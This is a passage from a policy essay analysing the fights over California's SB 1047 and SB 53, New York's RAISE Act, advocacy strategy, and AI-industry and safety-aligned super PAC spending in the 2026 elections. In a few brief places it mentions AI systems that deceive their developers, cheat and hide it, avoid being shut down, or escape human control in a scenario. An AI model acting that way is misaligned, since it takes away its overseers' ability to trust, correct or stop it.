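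The more serious difficulty was that the union was also trying to pass AB 2602, a bill on digital copies of performers. In the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024), its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities". Newsom signed it that September, and SAG-AFTRA published photographs of him with its president, Fran Drescher. He then vetoed SB 1047. Whatever he intended, signing AB 2602 let him give the actors one of the bills they most wanted while rejecting a bill they had been late to support.

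The best argument for the omnibus bill Wiblin had in mind is that Newsom could not have signed the actors' clauses and rejected the safety clauses if they had been in one bill. But combining them would have given everyone who disliked rules on digital replicas a reason to oppose SB 1047 as well, and Ball already thought it contained too much.

Economic Security California Action differed from the other allies because it had helped shape the bill from the start. Alexander's anonymous sources credited it with the idea of CalCompute, and he described a deal that combined its wish list with the safety community's in a single bill. The safety groups conceded little. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the state budget funded them. In return, the safety groups gained a sponsor with progressive credentials. They could also answer the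 complaint that the bill only imposed restrictions, because CalCompute would have given academics and start-ups access to computing they could not afford.

The partnership also continued into SB 53, and Economic Security California Action's own priorities remained visible. The group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) mentions wider access to computing power before the safety and transparency rules.

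### The complaint that catastrophe is too narrow a subject

Some possible allies thought the safety community had focused on the wrong harms. Kate Brennan is associate director of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy with a focus on the power of technology companies. In the article on the RAISE Act draft that GovTech reprinted, she said the institute broadly supported any effort to hold large models accountable. But she argued that a law that defines critical harm only as the worst disasters from the most advanced models misses the harm AI is already doing. Her examples were employers' surveillance of workers, injuries in workplaces where an algorithm sets the pace, and data centres that strain local power grids or sidestep environmental rules.

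She is right about the definitions. The RAISE draft defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries from a weapon of mass destruction, or a comparable disaster that a model caused with little human oversight. Injuries to warehouse workers caused by an algorithm would not count, however many there were.

Alex Bores preferred separate bills. He had worked on others about discrimination and lack of transparency in AI systems, and he wanted this one to deal only with models "on the edge of what we can build and what we understand". A law that selects models by training cost could miss small, cheap software such as a program that sets the pace in a warehouse, and the duties that suit a frontier developer would make little sense for a warehouse operator. Separate bills also let a legislature reject one without losing the others.

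The division works less well politically. A group like AI Now gets nothing from a catastrophe bill, so it has little reason to use its influence to support one. A governor can also cite laws on present harms as evidence that he has acted, as Newsom did in his veto message. NOW and SAG-AFTRA nevertheless accepted the division in 2024, backing SB 1047 as well as bills on deepfakes and digital replicas. Nunes told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

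### Who backed the next two bills

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed SB 53's supporters in its analysis for the 11 September hearing. The list for New York's RAISE Act is harder to reconstruct. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the original bill supported it, and named the kinds of supporter without giving a full list. The table compares both bills' supporters with SB 1047's at two dates. Safety groups backed all three bills.

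| Bill | Unions | Family, women's and performers' groups | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | SEIU California | None registered | Start-ups and investors |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | NOW, ParentsTogether, Fund Her, over 180 artists | Start-ups; Anthropic thought it good on balance |
| SB 53, September 2025 | SEIU California, Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Rights4Girls and others | Anthropic and start-ups |
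| RAISE Act, 2025 | None named by San Francisco Public Press | None named | Start-ups and venture capital firms |

The labour federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers supported SB 53 as well as SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA, NOW and UFCW are not among SB 53's registered supporters, but this doesn't prove that they had lost interest, since the list includes only organisations that submitted a position. Anthropic, which had sent a hedged letter on SB 1047, formally supported SB 53, explaining that the new bill relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Oakland Privacy, which would have supported SB 1047 only with amendments, supported SB 53 outright.

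The largest addition was a group of organisations that campaign on children and the internet. Shortly before Newsom's decision, several of them signed a joint letter organised by Encode AI (2025), arguing that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media arrived. NOW and Fund Her had made the same comparison a year earlier. It appeals because it links an unfamiliar fear to a mistake that parents have watched legislators make.

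It also blurs what the bill does. SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, which excludes a chatbot that harms one child. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the announcement from the governor's office, similarly described the law as designed to "enhance online safety". The phrase may have nothing to do with the letter, but a governor who wanted to sign a bill about catastrophic risk evidently found it useful to describe the bill as something more familiar.

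Ball had feared that safety would become a left-wing cause, and the lists are some evidence that it did. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed the California Democratic Party as a supporter of SB 53. The child-safety groups are slight evidence against his view, since they include the Parents Television and Media Council, which conservative activists founded to fight indecency on television. Republican legislators did not seem put off. Shannon Grove, who cast the only Senate vote against SB 1047 in May 2024, voted a year later for the early version of SB 53, which still contained the progressive sponsor's CalCompute. Conservatives and safety advocates were most clearly on the same side in the 2025 defeat of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

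Neither new bill became the omnibus that Wiblin had imagined. SB 53 contains nothing on digital replicas, disinformation or lost jobs. Its one substantial concession to outside allies is CalCompute, whose planning consortium will reserve three of its 14 seats for labour organisations. The unions and parents' groups endorsed a safety bill and pursued their own demands elsewhere, which explains how Ball could praise a bill that the "unholy alliance" also supported.

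### Whether the wider support changed anything

A broader coalition probably wasn't needed to win votes in the legislature. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, a month before the committee recorded a support list that came mostly from the safety community and its allies in technology. Governor Newsom was harder to persuade, and he vetoed the bill even though actors, women's groups and five union bodies supported it. A year later he signed a bill that had the support of fewer unions and lacked that of the actors' union. Child-safety groups may have helped the second bill, but its terms had changed far more than its coalition, and those terms drew on a report by Newsom's own experts.

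The coalition also did not keep SB 53 from being weakened. In September 2025 Wiener cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so they no longer cover outside specialists whom a company hires to test its models. The unions and the parents' groups stayed on as listed supporters. Because a weaker law on catastrophic risk is still a law against Big Tech, allies whose main interest lies elsewhere have little reason to fight over whether the protections extend to contractors.

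New York's experience fits the second lesson less well. When the RAISE Act reached Governor Kathy Hochul, more than nine in ten letters about it were in favour, but she signed it only on the condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, had already won passage of laws on social media and children's online safety, so he knew how to work with parents' groups. He told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California, and that he and his allies had failed to persuade her staff otherwise.

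## The third lesson: say openly that the concern is human extinction

The advocates who cut the bill back and those who looked for more allies both tried to make a law about catastrophic AI look like something legislators already knew, such as a disclosure rule or a check on Big Tech. Nate Soares (2025) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that this was the mistake. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. He wrote the essay in summer 2025, partly to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish.

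### The advice Soares gave

While some of his friends were helping to draft SB 1047, Soares advised them to say much more plainly that AI could cause human extinction, and to ask for rules with teeth. A commenter took this to mean a stricter version of the same bill, but Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that said it addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", with duties that followed from that danger. He did not say what those duties would have been, so the bill he had in mind is hard to compare with the one the legislature passed.

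Wiener and his allies made a more restrained case. The background attached to his office's statement on the veto lists risks to critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. It also cites a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* recommended the bill to Newsom and the legislature's leaders as "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. The bill came closest to Soares's fear in counting mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human oversight as one of several kinds of critical harm.

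The worry about extinction was public, but politicians mostly heard a milder version of it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence public statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. Volunteers asking sympathetic Californians to lobby their representatives said that SB 1047 would "decrease existential risk", the field's term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

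Soares thought listeners notice the gap. If advocates really believed that everyone was going to die, he asked, why would they propose annual reports? In the comments he said that someone who thinks AI is your most likely cause of death should tell you so. He considered it cowardly for a person with that belief to talk only about terrorists getting bioweapons, or to argue that the danger deserves attention even if it is very unlikely. Another commenter pointed out that people hear appeals about unlikely dangers so often that they have learned to ignore them. Soares added that by courage he meant the content of what people say, and that a speaker can name the danger politely and still tell a senator that he need not agree.

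His argument depends on too mild a description of SB 1047. He wrote that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which leaves out the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the penalties. His description fits SB 53 much better. A legislator who read SB 1047 could easily have concluded that its backers feared something grave.

### What a franker bill would have changed

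Soares is less confident that a franker bill could have passed than the tone of his essay suggests. He recalls telling the drafters that such a bill was less likely to pass, but that it would do more for the public conversation and would matter more if it became law. He admits that this memory could be hindsight. Looking back, he no longer has a strong opinion about which bill had the better odds. He argues that Newsom is hard to predict, and that because the actual bill is now known to have been vetoed, a different one might have done better. That is true, but the same is true of any other version of the bill, including a weaker one.

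One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, wished the bill had been weaker. Soares reports that this friend took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was "dead wrong", because a slightly more diluted bill might have become law. Soares conceded that each of them had read the evidence to suit his existing position, so it could not settle their disagreement. About three months after the essay appeared, Newsom signed SB 53. This supports the friend's view of what could pass, although the expert report and the governor's part in the drafting also helped. It does not bear on Soares's claim about the public conversation.

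He judged SB 1047's effect on that subject to be "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". He thought politicians had wrongly concluded from the bill that nobody can talk about AI killing everyone and expect serious people to listen, and that annual safety reports would deal with the problem pretty well. He suspected it had helped hold in place the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. He also blamed it for hardening some leading politicians, such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance, against what they saw as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry.

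Soares is probably wrong about what some of the bill's opponents heard. Democrats on the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives complained that SB 1047 was "skewed towards addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", and other opponents mocked the bill's backers as "Doomer billionaires". So at least some politicians and lobbyists understood that fear of extinction lay behind the bill, but did not find it credible. But the same quotations weaken the case for restraint, because the sponsors attracted the ridicule they had hoped to avoid and hardly got to argue that the risk was real.

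Soares's other worry, that a mild law makes the danger sound manageable, is harder to check. But a mild law can still raise the subject. SB 53 requires developers to report models that deceive them, a problem closer to the loss of control Soares fears than to a terrorist using a chatbot.

### The reply from Buck

The fullest disagreement came from a commenter who posts as Buck. He thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because opponents would have found it easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, and said it surely would not have been the AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it and probably persuaded Newsom to veto it.

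Soares named no one whom a franker bill would have won over. He thinks that talk of lesser dangers alienates people who fear extinction but dislike the milder rules, so the converts would presumably have come from that group. Nothing suggests that the governor belonged to it. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill looked only at the largest models, and a bill about superintelligence would have concentrated on them even more. He also asked for rules based on evidence, and human extinction cannot have a track record. Buck has the better argument about whether a franker bill could have become law in 2024.

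Buck also defended the drafters against the charge of timidity. The people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares replied that the phrase "extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at one moment and large at another, and that agreeing with someone in private takes less courage than writing the danger into a bill. Buck advises stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts a listener may find strange. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what humans have. He warned that speakers who treat a contested belief as obvious leave listeners wondering whether the speaker thinks they are idiots.

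Much of their disagreement is about how much the bill was worth. Buck thought SB 1047, though nowhere near enough, would have reduced the risk of AI systems taking control. If he is right, advocates who accept worse odds of passage in return for a better conversation give up some safety. Soares thinks that loss is small because he doubts safety reports would do much about superintelligence. A third commenter thought the bill should have been stronger and clearer if it went ahead at all. Since that was politically impossible, he would have preferred no bill to what happened.

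Buck and Soares also disagreed about why officials in Washington had become readier to listen. Buck attributed it almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well enough in the summer of 2023 that he started planning a book, and that elected officials were already surprising people with their openness in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington. He conceded that the conversation changed markedly after that release. He gave some credit to reports of AI systems that cheat and hide it, or avoid being shut down, and to the advocates who showed these examples to members of Congress. The examples partly support Buck, since only fairly capable systems behave that way, but somebody still had to take them to Congress. If officials are persuaded mainly by progress in AI, advocates lose little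 by passing the laws they can get in the meantime, whereas Soares thinks every guarded conversation wastes a chance and makes a later, franker one less believable.

Speaking frankly about extinction was also difficult because the people who wanted SB 1047 did not share one belief. Some commenters who agreed with Soares about speaking without shame rejected the claim in his book's title. One wrote that people who put the danger nearer 25 percent than 90 percent cannot honestly say "this should stop" without asking what a movement to stop it would do. He compared them to Iranians who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end but had little control over what replaced it. The bill's wider coalition was even more divided. Soares acknowledged that the text may simply have reflected Wiener's wish to deal with smaller disasters too. Economic Security California Action and the unions had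 joined for other reasons, and a bill that opened with Soares's belief would have misrepresented their views.

### Losing the vote and changing the debate

After the veto, months before Soares published his essay, Scott Alexander argued that a campaign can fail to pass a law and still change what people are willing to discuss. He wrote that safety advocates had made politicians and the public notice their belief that AI would soon be powerful and potentially dangerous, and had forced their opponents to state the opposite belief. Nobody would be able to lie about which side they had been on once the effects of advanced AI became clear. He expected a policy victory the next year or, failing that, in a later year.

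Alexander and Soares agree that a losing bill can be worth fighting for, but they disagree about which belief this one put on the record. "Potentially dangerous" covers both an attack on the power grid and human extinction. If someone uses AI to cause a disaster of the kind SB 1047 listed, the bill's supporters can point to their warning. But if Soares is right about what is coming, the public record of the 2024 fight will show that advocates mostly warned about a smaller danger.

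The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently left OpenAI, suggested in *In Support of SB 1047* that opponents feared any legislature acknowledging that worries about AI catastrophe deserve attention. On that view, even a modest statute would have shifted the debate, because a state would have declared the subject serious. Soares would answer that the effect depends on what the statute declares serious.

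There is a little evidence that the fight over SB 1047 raised the standing of the advocates who lost it. Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist Encode hired during the campaign for the bill, spoke to a columnist as SB 53 neared its final votes in September 2025. According to the column, which Jewish World Review republished, legislators had once dismissed Encode as nobodies but now gave it "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Tratten credited persistence, but she was not a neutral judge of her client's success. Encode had also gained that standing while promoting a much weaker bill, in the guarded language Soares dislikes.

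The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, took a similar approach. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote that the companies wanted to "be accountable to no one" and called for legislation to hold Big Tech to its commitments. A year later the institute's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2025), applauded Newsom for signing SB 53 and called it a landmark moment, but said more work remained. Despite its earlier call for a pause, the institute argued for both bills largely in terms of corporate accountability and common-sense safeguards.

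### How lawmakers respond to plain talk of extinction

Soares's own evidence comes from private conversations and his book. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, along with a superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this might begin within three years.

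Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for the book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the last had no time, which is a striking response to a book with that title. Soares also acknowledged that famous strangers mostly ignored their emails and that most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private were not yet willing to do so in public, which matters most to anyone hoping to pass a bill, because votes are public.

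The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but was still unsure the bill should have been franker, because courage that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Another participant in the discussion agreed about the earlier period. He had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 and remembered strong private resistance to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought that by 2025 honesty no longer made advocates less effective.

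Officials can also take the danger seriously without accepting the remedy. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, when an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, while Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the real problem.

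The largest body of evidence comes from Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and since November 2024 its staff have met lawmakers one by one to tell them about extinction risk. Leticia García Martínez (2025) described roughly the first six months of this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, usually with one colleague. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with lawmakers' staff alone.

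ControlAI reported larger totals for 2025, with more than 200 parliamentarians briefed "without mincing words" and over 110 UK lawmakers who had joined its campaign. It estimated that about half of the lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. The work also led to two debates in the House of Lords and to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified. The supporters listed on ControlAI's website include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. By July 2026 the campaign had more than 125 backers, according to Fortune (2026).

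That is good evidence that explicit talk of extinction doesn't make legislators stop listening, but much weaker evidence about how a franker SB 1047 would have fared. ControlAI counted its own successes and had no comparison group of lawmakers who heard a milder argument, so nobody can tell how many would have signed anyway. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be more receptive than their colleagues. The statement they signed was also milder than what ControlAI wants, which is to prohibit superintelligence. Fortune described the campaign as asking the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Signing such a statement carries little political risk, especially for members of the House of Lords, whom voters can't remove.

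A governor deciding whether to sign a bill is in a different position, with companies lobbying him and a deadline to meet. Testing whether frankness helps at that point would require presenting the same bill to similar groups of legislators, making the extinction argument openly to only one group, and comparing their votes. Soares's dinners and ControlAI's briefings included no such comparison.

The available polls do not compare messages either. Kleinman cited figures showing that 82 percent of Republicans want limits on what AI may do and that more than 70 percent of voters want the government to set safety standards, but people can hold those views without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Californians had not needed to hear about extinction to support SB 1047. They favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together, and Newsom vetoed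 it anyway.

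## The fourth lesson: build political strength with money, officials and votes

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought the bill had lost because rich people with long-standing ties to Governor Newsom opposed it, while its supporters had no such ties. They doubted that milder terms, more allies or franker speech would have changed his mind. Scott Alexander made this case on Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. If he was right, advocates needed to build the same kind of influence.

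### Newsom's donors and allies

Alexander did not believe Newsom's complaint that the bill left out smaller models. He looked instead for people Newsom owed something, and put the venture capitalist Ron Conway first. By Alexander's account, Conway is one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry against it and gave $200,000 to the campaign.

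Alexander states the donation and the recall work as facts, but writes only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. The idea that Newsom vetoed the bill in return for Conway's support is a guess, and Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared, since plenty of other people had as much invested in AI. He says something similar "probably applies" to Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other Silicon Valley opponents of the bill. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so Newsom's friendliness to the industry could explain both the 2021 gift and the 2024 veto.

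Share prices were another reason for Alexander to doubt that arguments had decided the bill's fate. Opponents had predicted that the bill would devastate AI in California. Prediction markets gave it a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before the veto, so investors who believed the warnings should have bid prices up by about a third of the expected damage after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ index. This is evidence against a disaster, but it doesn't rule out a modest cost. If the law would have cut those companies' value by 1 percent, its veto would have raised their prices by only a third of a percent, which is too little to notice on an ordinary trading day.

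The best-documented pressure came from politicians. *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure*, a post-mortem by Tech:NYC, which speaks for New York technology companies, mostly objected to the bill's terms. But it also blamed the process, because the bill lacked the backing of many of California's most prominent elected officials. Representative Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging a veto. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and one of Newsom's closest allies, also opposed the bill and thought it would hurt the city's economy. Signing it would therefore have meant overruling some of his party's leaders.

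Alexander had theories about why Pelosi opposed the bill, too. The ordinary one was that she represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors in technology. He also passed on two that he called conspiratorial. One was that she held shares in AI companies, and the other was that she wanted to stop Wiener from winning a House seat she hoped to leave to her daughter Christine. In May 2026 Pelosi did endorse Wiener's opponent for the seat, but it was Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, not Christine.

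Influence and argument are also hard to separate in these letters. Alexander quotes a passage that traces part of the politicians' case to an article by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, and notes that she had founded a billion-dollar start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Pelosi may still have found Li's argument convincing, and Li may have believed it.

### Why public support counted for little

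Advocates did have public support, at least in polling. Opponents released a poll that Alexander parodied as asking people whether they supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation with a giant bureaucracy. Supporters responded with the jointly worded poll, which found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent opposed. Democrats, Republicans, young people, older people and technology workers all supported the bill strongly.

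Poll wording matters most on subjects people haven't thought about. Few Californians had an opinion on the bill before a pollster called, so the question supplied nearly everything they knew about it. A person who hears "safety testing" will tend to approve but may disapprove after hearing "bureaucracy" instead. Joint drafting removes the slant because either side can reject a loaded phrase. But a jointly drafted poll still measures what people think after a fair summary, which most voters never heard.

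Polling on New York's RAISE Act calls for the same caution. Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a New Republic article, cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of respondents supported the act. The gap between 84 and 62 percent doesn't show that New Yorkers wanted regulation more than Californians did, since the pollsters asked about a different bill a year later.

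A governor also cares about how strongly people hold a view. If one in a hundred supporters of SB 1047 had held the veto against Newsom at an election, that would have been about six voters in every thousand, and they would have been hard to find. An investor who had organised a campaign for him would remember the decision and could raise it with him in person. Alexander concluded that his side's opponents had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", while his own side had not existed that long and cared about too many other things to work on recall elections.

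### Two networks of AI money

Both sides then turned to elections, working through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. The AI industry modeled its effort on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. Other politicians could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the crypto lobby.

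Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million behind it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had campaigned loudly against SB 1047, gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, though its spokesperson told Janssen that any claim that it opposes regulation is "flat wrong". In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

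Conway, whom Alexander had suspected in 2024, was the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's funders, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. His funding makes it more likely that he cared about AI rules at the time of SB 1047, but it isn't evidence of what he asked Newsom to do. In October 2026 he stepped back from the group, and his spokesperson ruled out any further donations.

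A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. The network favours stronger safeguards and would let federal law override state laws only once the federal rules are robust. Its non-profit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Its super PACs include Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

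Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a report in The Intercept, though many people took it for election money. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own. The restriction matters less than it seems, because paying for a group's other work frees the rest of its funds for campaigns.

By the midterms, the safety side was spending on the same scale as its opponents. Public First said it spent over $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Much of the safety side's new money came from people who had made their fortunes in AI, which left its candidates open to attack.

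### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks took opposite sides in the congressional race of Alex Bores, the assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act. His Manhattan district was safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose the winner. Bores made AI central to his campaign. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, that most of the candidates would vote alike in Congress, and that he could offer expertise on a subject Congress was neglecting. His platform included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. He later added a tax on AI to compensate people who lost work.

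Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, before Governor Hochul had signed his bill. Its advertisements attacked him for working at the data company Palantir, taking donations from Palantir employees and receiving support from rival PACs. Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with his campaign, thought the group wanted to show every member of Congress that regulating AI meant "complete political destruction".

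Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, won by about 39 percent to 35 percent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* broke down the spending by AI groups, and the table adds the other large outside spender.

| Outside spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | Just over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
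| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people with links to the safety movement | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | Elect Lasher | At least $10 million |

The first four rows add up to the $27 million that most reports give for the race. Sledge's analysis of federal election filings puts the two main networks' share at $21.3 million, which matches the first two rows. Published figures for Public First's part vary more. Janssen reported $10 million on the morning of the vote, and Our Town Downtown reported $11 million just after it. These early figures are probably lower because much of the money arrived late. Stan and NDTV Profit later reported about $15 million, roughly $2 million more than the filings suggest, and neither explains the difference. Using that higher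 figure, the three pro-Bores groups in the table spent almost $21 million, the amount Leading the Future accused them of spending.

AI groups therefore spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. But the $27 million excludes Bloomberg's spending. With his money included, spending to elect Lasher or defeat Bores reached at least $18 million, nearly as much as the spending on Bores's side.

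Leading the Future set out to beat a legislator who wrote a state AI law, and he lost. One plausible reading is that other legislators may now be more reluctant to write such laws. An analyst in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) had expected the winning side to use the race as a warning to other legislators, because one junior congressman would have little effect on legislation. But Leading the Future issued a bland statement about its priorities and didn't mention the win.

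Others think the attacks helped Bores by making him nationally known and bringing in money from the attackers' opponents. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll, while the May polls had him either ahead or behind by four points or less. This evidence for a backlash is only suggestive, because Lasher's odds also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, as other candidates faded.

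The third reading is that AI money mattered little on either side. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a former director of policy for Hochul, and both endorsed him. Voters who cared about AI also did not clearly reject regulation by choosing him, since Lasher, according to Stan, campaigned on AI safety too. Transformer lists his support for a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on government use of AI for mass surveillance, and insurance for workers' wages. In his victory speech he told the two companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment.

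Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic either. That seems about right, since Bores lost by four points to a better-connected candidate. The case for spending heavily on a safety champion is weaker, because he lost with an enormous budget behind him. Some of that money may have hurt him. One reader of Transformer's article wrote that Bores would be more credible on AI if he weren't "taking millions from Anthropic", although Anthropic's own gift could not be used for elections.

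### Wiener's election and the midterms

Scott Wiener won Pelosi's seat against Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat who had Pelosi's endorsement and support from organised labour. Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, the day after the election. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported him ahead by 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted, and Chan expected the gap to narrow significantly. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which cites TechCrunch.

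Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, thus reached Congress over the objections of the most powerful Democrat who had opposed the bill. His victory isn't proof that voters rewarded him for the bill, because he was also known for his work on housing and gay rights. In his statement after the vote, as quoted in the L.A. Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), he put housing first and mentioned AI after health care, transit and science.

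Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law who made it central to his campaign, also won a House seat with Public First's help. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it chose safer seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections; most had gone to primaries.

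Wins in those primaries are also weak evidence about the politics of AI, because the advertisements often did not mention AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on a commercial for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that called him a "MAGA warrior". The commercial did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would help "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination.

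The industry's one big gamble in November failed. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the same network, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, whom crypto money had helped to defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat after campaigning on unease about data centres.

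*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Bores as saying that allying with the worst of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". However, a national swing to the Democrats explains at least part of those results. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including several endorsed by Public First. Voters punishing the AI industry would have had little reason to reject Public First's candidates.

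### AI as a voting issue

AI had plainly become more important to voters since 2024. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

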